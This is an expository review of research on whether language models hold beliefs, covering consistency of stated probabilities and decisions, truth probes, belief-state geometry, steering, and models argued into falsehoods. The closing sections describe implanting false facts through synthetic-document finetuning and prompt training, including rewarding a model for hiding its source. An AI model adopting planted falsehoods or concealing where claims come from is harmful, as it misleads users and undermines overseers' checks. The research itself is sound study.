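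The study tested nine models in three domains. In the medical domain, a model read survey data about a person, such as age, blood pressure history and smoking, and judged whether the person had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the scientific domain, it read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and each model gave sixteen answers about each one.

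Three of the sixteen were judgments of probability: a number, a choice from five phrases between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and a choice from five ranges. The other thirteen were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend a test for kidney disease. The remaining twelve described what was at stake in three different ways, at four levels each. At one level, for example, the model had to do the following:

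- recommend the test if the probability of disease was at least 20%
- decide about the test when missing a case was four times as bad as testing a healthy person
- accept or decline a bet that won 4 points if the person had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise

An agent that cares only about expected value should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same credence in all three cases. For instance, if the agent's credence is p, the bet has a positive expected value when 4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.2.

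Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which affects all sixteen answers. For each decision j, their equation is

logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The values of α and β depend on the question but not on the case, and β has to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The equation is easier to follow in terms of odds:

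odds of "yes" = (odds corresponding to z / odds corresponding to the threshold)^β

Suppose the threshold is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and β is 2. If z is 0.5, its odds are four times those of the threshold, so the odds of "yes" are 16 to 1 and the model answers "yes" about 94% of the time. If z is 0.2, it answers "yes" half the time, and if z is 0.1, about 16% of the time. A larger β makes the change from "no" to "yes" sharper as z rises, as a lower temperature sharpened the answers about rain. The numerical probabilities the model states are supposed to scatter around z.

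The equation's simplicity is important. If Smolin and Wilder had allowed arbitrarily complicated rules, a single number could have encoded any set of sixteen answers, and successful predictions would have meant little.

They fitted the equation to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three judgments of probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. If a model stated 15% and chose "somewhat unlikely", for example, they might predict that it would accept the bet with a prize of 9 points and decline the one with a prize of 4. They then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

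The predictions were scored by how often the equation correctly ranked two cases with different answers, which guessing would do half the time. For highly capable models, the score was between 80% and 95%, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models also tended to say "yes" more often when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy, while the strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed value of z.

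Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. The second number should have helped if a model's willingness to act had varied between patients for reasons unrelated to the disease. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Asking for a percentage, though crude, therefore seems to be a good way to measure whatever z is in a strong model.

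### New framings, new domains and different trains of thought

The separate values of α can hide inconsistencies. Suppose that a model recommends a test when z is above 0.2 but accepts the equivalent bet only when z is above 0.5. The equation can predict both decisions with different values of α, even though the model is treating equivalent problems differently. Smolin and Wilder found differences of this kind in weaker models, which often needed a higher z before they would bet, either by mistake or possibly because of an aversion to risk. The differences were largely absent in the strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra.

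A stricter test used the same α and β for every question and took the threshold, τ, from the prompt:

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Smolin and Wilder fitted this equation to two of the three ways of describing the stakes and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed the description and the domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. An observer who had never seen such a model bet or play Werewolf could therefore predict fairly well which bets it would accept about a suspected werewolf. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

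All the prompts told the model to reason before it answered, so a strong model could write "about 15%", compare that with the threshold in the prompt, and answer accordingly. Consistent answers would still be an achievement, because the model would have to reach a similar estimate each time, but they might depend on writing the estimate down.

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's written reasoning affects the probability it gives. For 30 cases in each domain, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning tended to be more alike than answers that followed different pieces. The choice of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers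 to a given case.

They also used probabilities stated after one piece of reasoning to predict decisions made after another, and vice versa. These predictions were usually better than chance, but worse than predictions based on the same piece. Some of what z measures therefore comes from the trained network, and some develops as the model reasons, which makes it harder to say which entity has the belief. Averaging over repeated samples may also combine several different estimates, none of which is close to the average.

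### What a model says mattered most

A model can choose consistently without being able to report what determines its choices. Freedman and Toni tested four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, on pairs of options that differed in four attributes. In one version, the options were drugs with low, medium or high efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other in at least one way. The model had to choose the drug that would help patients most over five years and name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

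Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, and drug B has medium efficacy and high safety. A is one level better on efficacy, which counts for 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and B is two levels better on safety, which counts for 1 × 2 = 2. If the drugs are otherwise equal, the weights predict that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety, even though it gives efficacy more weight in general.

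On 100 new problems, the weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one the weights identified only 61.0% of the time. Disagreement was 42.0% where the two leading attributes were nearly equal and 11.0% where one was clearly ahead. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models named the symmetry in only 0.3% of their answers, so they were not naming attributes at random.

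Freedman and Toni tested which account of the reasons was better in 314 cases where the weights and the model pointed to different attributes. Removing the information about the attribute that the weights had identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute that the model had named.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak kind of "superficial belief", a term they base on Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief is a matter of stable patterns in behaviour. But the weights describe what a model favours in a drug, so in Ramsey's terms they are closer to desires than to credences. The models failed mainly at reporting their own reasons, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked about patients and werewolves. The two results are compatible, since a person can judge the chance of rain well but be wrong about why she bought a particular coat. Together they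 suggest that a model whose stated percentages are informative may still explain its decisions unreliably.

### Arguing a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

A language model may act on a belief and later give it up in a long argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs that support so many others that a person would keep them even when unable to answer an objection. They chose five claims that seemed suitable: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4.

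Each conversation began with a false claim, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured the model without offering any evidence about the Earth. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model could not know anything because it merely repeated its training data, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticized its style of argument. They counted the model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment.

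Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five new conversations for each model and claim. Every model gave way in at least one conversation, the older ones usually within three to eight turns. Some newer models resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to sceptical arguments about knowledge.

A Bayesian's probability that the Earth is round should hardly have changed. "You only repeat your training data" is equally likely to be true whether the Earth is round or flat, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same. A user's claim to know that the Earth is flat is some evidence, but very little compared with the evidence that it is round.

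The experiment does not show how easily the models give way, because one failure in five conversations was enough to count. It also treats suspending judgment like endorsing a falsehood, although many philosophy students have briefly suspended judgment about the external world without acting any differently. Sokol and colleagues tested neither people nor less central claims, so their results cannot show that models protect these five claims less than people do, or that models protect them no more than other claims. Their description of the procedure is also inconsistent about whether a conversation ended when the model first gave way or continued for all 20 turns.

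Above all, they recorded only what the models wrote. They excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but a model may answer hypothetically without saying so. Smolin and Wilder's method could help. After a model writes that the Earth is flat, researchers could ask it to make a series of decisions that depend on the Earth's shape. If the decisions still fit a round Earth, the pressure has changed only the model's stated answer.

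Even if the beliefs themselves changed, this would not contradict Smolin and Wilder, who tested single decisions rather than long arguments. Someone can have coherent opinions at every moment and still be easy to talk out of them. But if the beliefs did change, a credence that researchers measure at the start of a conversation may poorly predict what the model will do by the end.

### A belief or a useful summary?

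Smolin and Wilder collected up to 8,000 answers from each model in each domain. Their equation summarizes these answers with at most 500 values of z and a few dozen other numbers, and it loses fairly little information for strong models. Dennett would call this a real pattern, like the stripes in his row of dots. A dispositionalist could reasonably say that a strong model has a degree of belief about each patient, at least while it is processing the case.

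However, the imaginary spam filter would pass the same test more easily. If someone changed its cut-off sixteen times, its posterior of 0.93 for the "prize" message would predict every decision. Passing the test therefore cannot distinguish a system with beliefs from one that only calculates. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Bennett would ask whether attributing a belief unites many kinds of behaviour that no simpler rule covers. The three domains are a start, but every decision in them involves comparing a likelihood with a threshold.

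Smolin and Wilder gave z the scale of a probability by assuming that the stated numbers scatter around it, so the experiments also don't show that z is a probability. Other scales would fit the same choices, as with the umbrella owner whose degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that are not directly probabilities. A representationalist would ask whether any state inside the network corresponds to z and helps produce the answers, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

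Predictable answers can also be incoherent. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Is the label X?" only when z is above 0.6, and "yes" to "Is the label not X?" only when z is below 0.2. When z is 0.4, the model says "no" to both. An observer who knows z and the two thresholds can predict both answers perfectly, although they contradict each other. None of Smolin and Wilder's sixteen questions was negated, so their results do not conflict with those of Li and colleagues.

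Incoherence alone is a poor reason to deny that models have beliefs, because people are incoherent too. Psychologists have found that people make mistakes about Linda the bank teller and also tend to give three or more exclusive possibilities probabilities that add up to more than 1, as Jev did. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from arational ones, like a toaster, to which standards of rationality do not apply. A model of either kind could give incoherent probabilities.

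The kind of incoherence matters more. Jev's errors were largest when it was uncertain and small when it was confident, roughly as one might expect of a person making rough estimates. Qwen's next-token probabilities were incoherent even when they were close to 0 or 1. When the label was "entailment", they averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". If a person confidently denied that a label applied and then also denied that it did not apply, we would probably suspect that they had misunderstood one of the questions before concluding that they held both opinions. Qwen's next-token probabilities warrant the same suspicion, since they may partly measure how readily the network produces the word "yes".

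## Looking for beliefs inside trained networks

Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a model's answers about a patient from one number, but the answers don't reveal whether anything inside the network corresponds to it. An observer who sees only outputs can miss even a large difference between two learners. Imagine a machine that prints letters in pairs and has a hidden switch. The opening letter of each pair is equally likely to be A or B, wherever the switch is. The closing letter is always A when the switch is on red and always B when it is on blue. Nina gives red a probability of 0.9, and Omar gives it 0.1. Just before a pair begins, they make the same prediction about the next letter:

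Nina: P(A) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Omar: P(A) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5

For the closing letter, however, Nina gives A a probability of 0.9 and Omar gives it 0.1. They disagree about the switch from the start, but an observer who recorded only their predictions for the next letter would see no difference between them until the opening letter had appeared.

Shanahan argued that a bare language model only estimates which words are likely to come next. If a network's internal activity distinguishes red from blue when its next-token probabilities are the same for both, the network must contain some information about the source of the text that those probabilities leave out. That information would be a candidate for a belief, though it would not be enough for one by itself.

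### The ideal observer of a hidden source

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such information in small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained each network only on the symbols produced by a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between a few hidden states and outputs a symbol at every move.

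An ideal observer who knows how the source works can calculate from the symbols how likely each hidden state is. After every symbol, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

new P(state j) = [sum over all i of P(state i) × P(symbol and move to j | state i)] / P(symbol)

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point first gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, they must be the fixed pair, because a random 0 would be followed by another 0. If they are 1 and 0, two positions remain possible.

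| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows exactly where the source is, but gives the next digit even odds because that digit is random. After 1 and then 0, the observer gives even odds because it does not know where the source is.

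At each point in a text, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these activations that best matched the ideal observer's probabilities. For a source with three hidden states, the observer's probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and weighted sums of a network's 64 activations reproduced it. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the texts, so the regression alone had not produced it.

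That source can't show whether the network tracks the observer's probabilities or only next-symbol probabilities, because the first can be worked out from the second. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a source that prints two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The observer can arrive at 36 sets of probabilities, many of which imply the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between the observer's sets of probabilities, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between next-digit predictions, R² was only 0.31. The network had distinguished many situations that called for the same next-digit prediction, as Nina's and Omar's situations did.

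This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. It wasn't inevitable, because a transformer can use all the earlier symbols again at every step and so could leave some of the computation until later. Shai and colleagues also mention a network with hand-chosen weights that predicts this source perfectly without representing the observer's probabilities in this simple linear form. Two networks can therefore behave alike but work differently, as Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally do.

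### "Belief state" as a technical term

Shai and colleagues call the ideal observer's probabilities a "belief state", by which they mean only a set of probabilities over the hidden states of a source, given the symbols seen so far. A belief state in this sense need not involve a desire, an action or the acceptance of any sentence as true. By the same definition, the imaginary spam filter is in a belief state of 0.93 for spam and 0.07 for other mail when it reads the "prize" message.

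The observer's probabilities also begin as modelling probabilities, since they belong to a theorist's description of how best to predict the source. The fact that they can be read off the activations is evidence that the network carries the same information, but they are represented probabilities only if the network also uses them. Shai and colleagues did not directly test whether it does, and say they do not know whether their networks contain a mechanism for Bayesian updating.

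### From toy sources to language models

The networks studied in 2024 dealt with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step instead of looking back over the text. It also proposes an explanation of how transformers build this geometry through attention, which moves information between positions in a text. Ordinary language remains a difficulty despite both results, because it has far too many possible hidden states for a network to store a separate probability for each.

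Some of those states may be combinations of independent factors, such as the topic of a text and the mood of its author. Five independent factors with three states each have 3^5 = 243 combinations, and specifying the probability of every combination takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities sum to one. A network that tracks each factor separately needs only two numbers per factor, or ten in total. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), trained networks do roughly this, using about two dimensions of their activity for each factor. This makes the theory more plausible for large models, although real topics and moods are seldom independent.

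Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to English. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The direction stayed the same for about twenty tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea trained a small transformer on the text alone and compared it with an ideal observer who knew the ring and the writer's probabilities. The observer identified the current direction 76.2% of the time, and a probe of the small network did so 57.7% of the time. The probe's fit to the observer's full set of probabilities was moderate (R² = 0.49). A second network, trained on text in which the nudge could jump to any direction, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the first network's success came from recognizing the traces that each direction left in the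 text, and relatively little from learning the ring.

Large language models can apparently do something similar with sources that first appear in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. They did not train the language models further. Probes recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. For many sources, the activations contained more information about the hidden state than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

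The models' own predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail, typically predicted about as well as a rule that considers only the last three to five letters. Probes could extract better predictions from its activations than the model itself produced. A network may therefore contain information that its output only partly reflects, and a good fit between a probe and the ideal observer can make the network seem to use more of that information than it does.

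### Training a truth probe

For a claim such as "The Earth orbits the Sun", there is no hidden Markov model to supply the right probabilities. Researchers instead look for an internal mark of truth. They give a language model sentences that they have already labelled true or false and record its activations at the end of each sentence, where the network has had a chance to process all the words. The simplest truth probe multiplies each activation, h, by a weight, w, and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

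p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ))

An algorithm adjusts the probe's weights to bring p close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The language model does not change, and the probe never receives the words. Researchers then test the probe on sentences about a new subject. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, for example, trained probes on five subjects, such as cities and inventions, and tested them on a sixth. Their probes were small neural networks, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways than the probe described above.

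In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes did well on scientific facts, so the philosophers negated some of the sentences, producing ones such as "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Test sentences | Accuracy in three late layers |
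|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated facts | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies | 53–60% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so these probes had not detected a general mark of truth. A probe could get this result if it responded mainly to whether the words in a sentence usually occur together, since "Earth", "orbit" and "Sun" do so with or without "doesn't".

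Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more training sentences would probably help, but they think one problem would remain. Researchers can label only claims whose truth they are sure of, and those claims also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would pass the same tests as one that detected truth. The probes' results would differ on disputed claims, where a truth probe would be most useful but nobody can check its results.

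A probe's probabilities also may not be the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is reliably wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle thinks and can be very accurate, but they are not his uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe learns whatever function of the activations predicts the labels correctly. An output of 0.8 may be a good estimate of the probability that the sentence is true, given the activations, even if nothing in the network amounts to a credence of 0.8.

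### What newer probes achieve

Part of the trouble with negation seems to depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained simple probes at every layer of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked almost every false negated sentence above the true ones. By the middle layers, they handled both affirmative and negated sentences well. The choice of layer can't fully explain the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used late layers, but they also used an older model and more complicated probes.

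Poulis and colleagues found that probes were much less dependable when the model had to work something out. Checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", for example, requires looking up five facts and keeping count. Probes for simple facts carried over poorly to such sentences and to arithmetic. Telling the model to judge whether a sentence was correct also changed the direction in its activity that best separated true sentences from false ones.

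For simple facts, a single probe can now distinguish true from false statements across many versions of a model. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-32B with sentences about cities, Spanish translations, and the negations of both, then applied it unchanged to fifteen further-trained versions of the model. Given one true and one false statement from a new set, the probe ranked the true one higher between 94% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the version. It was less reliable at classifying individual statements, typically recognizing half of the true ones with a cut-off that let through only 1% of false ones.

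Comparing probes with wording alone makes both their successes and their failures clearer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. After training on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the probes were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, while a classifier given only the wording was 49% accurate. It is hard to see how a probe could do this without finding something connected with truth. But after training only on "larger than" sentences, the smaller model's probe was 7% accurate on "smaller than" sentences, and the larger model's probe was 55% accurate.

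There is a plausible reason why training on text should produce an internal mark of truth at all. Suppose that half of all authors always name the right capital city, and the other half choose at random from a hundred. If an author correctly names the capital of France, the probability that the author is reliable rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

If the author was right about the capital of France, a network should be about 99% confident that the author will also get the capital of Peru right. If the author was wrong about France, it should be 1% confident. A network that registers whether the earlier statement was true can therefore predict the later one better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer network trained on text of this kind and finds that it develops a direction for truth, which it uses to adjust its confidence in the next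 answer. In this text, though, a true statement is just one that a reliable author would write, so the experiment cannot show whether the direction represents truth or expert agreement.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

To say what a better probe should find, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

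- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** it fits the rules of logic or probability, and does not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

The probes that LLaMA 30b defeated were fairly accurate on plain facts but incoherent, since they often accepted both a sentence and its negation. A method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 can fail in the opposite way. It trains a probe without any labels, using pairs of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives them p⁺ and p⁻, the penalty is

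(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term requires the two numbers to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to every sentence. The penalty is 0.01 if the numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 if both are 0.5. But a probe can avoid any penalty by giving 1 to every sentence that contains "not" and 0 to every sentence that doesn't. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the probes learned it anyway on Levinstein and Herrmann's sentences. Such a probe gives coherent probabilities to each pair, but it would give 1 to the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

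The penalty is also lower for extreme numbers, however uncertain the model is. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its penalty from 0.16 to 0.0001 by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead. Its numbers are therefore poor evidence of a credence, even if they obey the rules of probability.

Marks and Tegmark's probes could do very well on Spanish translations and very badly on "smaller than" statements, which shows why uniformity is a separate condition. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition partly because it is useful to people studying a model. A model might track truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers. They accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to read those beliefs on a new subject.

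A similar objection applies to accuracy. A model trained entirely on lies could draw sensible conclusions from them, and it seems odd to say it has no beliefs just because those conclusions are false. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge the objection's force, but reply that it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true. They also say that many theories of belief do not require an internal representation of truth, so a dispositionalist need not accept their conditions. They look inside language models because, as they saw it in 2024, the models' behaviour offered too little evidence. That reason is weaker now that coding agents act on files and strong models make consistent series of decisions.

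### Changing the activity to test for use

Reading information from a network does not show that the network uses it. If a spam filter keeps the whole text of a message in memory, a program could read the message's length from that memory even if the filter never takes length into account. A complicated probe may also compute the information itself. If a network stores two digits separately, a powerful enough probe could calculate whether they match, even though the network never does. A linear probe cannot make that calculation from the two digits alone, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

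To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it now recommends the newspaper, which would give at least some shelter, the state was apparently guiding its advice as a belief would.

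Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test. They asked models whether statements were true or false, altered the activity that their probes had identified, and measured the probabilities the models gave to the words "true" and "false". A change in these probabilities is evidence that the activity matters, but it is weaker evidence than a change in advice about umbrellas, because the altered activity might only prepare the model to say one of the two words.

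Balcells and colleagues ran a similar test on the hidden-source probabilities. They found a linear map, f, from the observer's probabilities to the activations, and used it to replace the current probabilities with a target:

new activations = old activations + f(target) − f(current)

When the researchers did this at the last ten positions of a text, in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions moved towards those the target implied. Injecting randomly chosen probabilities did not produce the same shift. When they intervened too early in the network, later layers often restored the original prediction.

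These results are much stronger evidence than a good fit between a probe and the ideal observer, but they do not settle what information the models were using. The observer's probabilities determine the next-letter probabilities, so an intervention that changes the first normally changes the second. The intervention might therefore have worked only through the part that concerns the next letter. A decisive test would resemble turning Nina into Omar. It would change the probability of red from 0.9 to 0.1, leave the prediction for the opening letter at 0.5, and check whether the model then expected B as the closing letter. Balcells and colleagues changed the activity in ways that left the next-letter prediction alone, and the change was still present in later layers. They say it is unresolved whether the change affects predictions beyond the next letter.

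### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also give a model a new belief and then check which measurements detect it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models believe false claims, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the claim in the prompt, and the second edited the weights thought to store the fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

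A model that believed the claim about cakes should apply it in related tasks as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked models for smart-oven code, advice on safety in bakery kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had the claim in their prompt and models trained on documents both tended to apply it in such tasks. Editing the weights rarely had this effect.

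Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, and by having another language model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim only in a prompt often stopped asserting it, while those trained on the documents usually kept asserting it and sometimes argued back. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to the models trained on documents.

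The plausibility of the claim mattered a good deal. A model trained on documents about a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A simple yes or no to whether the model believed the law would therefore be misleading.

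Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so even when the claim appeared only in a model's prompt and the model soon abandoned it in argument. The probe may have been detecting what the model was treating as true for the conversation. If so, it might also classify flat-earth claims as true in a model playing a flat-earther.

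In a harder test, they implanted twenty false facts and twenty true ones in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell false from true, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

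Training a new model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact appeared in a special section of its prompt. They mainly measured how often the model acted on a new false fact without mentioning that section. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. The beliefs, if they were beliefs, held up less well when challenged than those produced by training separately on each fact.

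The measure is also rather strict, because it doesn't count an answer as showing belief if the answer cites a source for the claim. When the original model's answers agreed with a false fact, they nearly always cited a source. But a person who says "According to the notice, the office is closed" may well believe that the office is closed. Some of the increase could therefore reflect a change in whether the model cites its source.

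Sutradhar and Roger looked inside the network for signs of doubt that its outputs did not show. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words it would tend to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for a true fact. This suggests that the trained model was not internally labelling the false fact as false, though it might represent falsehood in a way that the lens does not translate into those words.

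Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the false fact and never naming its source, even in its written reasoning. The model did better on several tests of belief, but they say those tests became harder to trust. The training had rewarded almost exactly the behaviour that the tests measured, so a model could have earned the reward by learning not to mention the source, whether or not it believed the fact.
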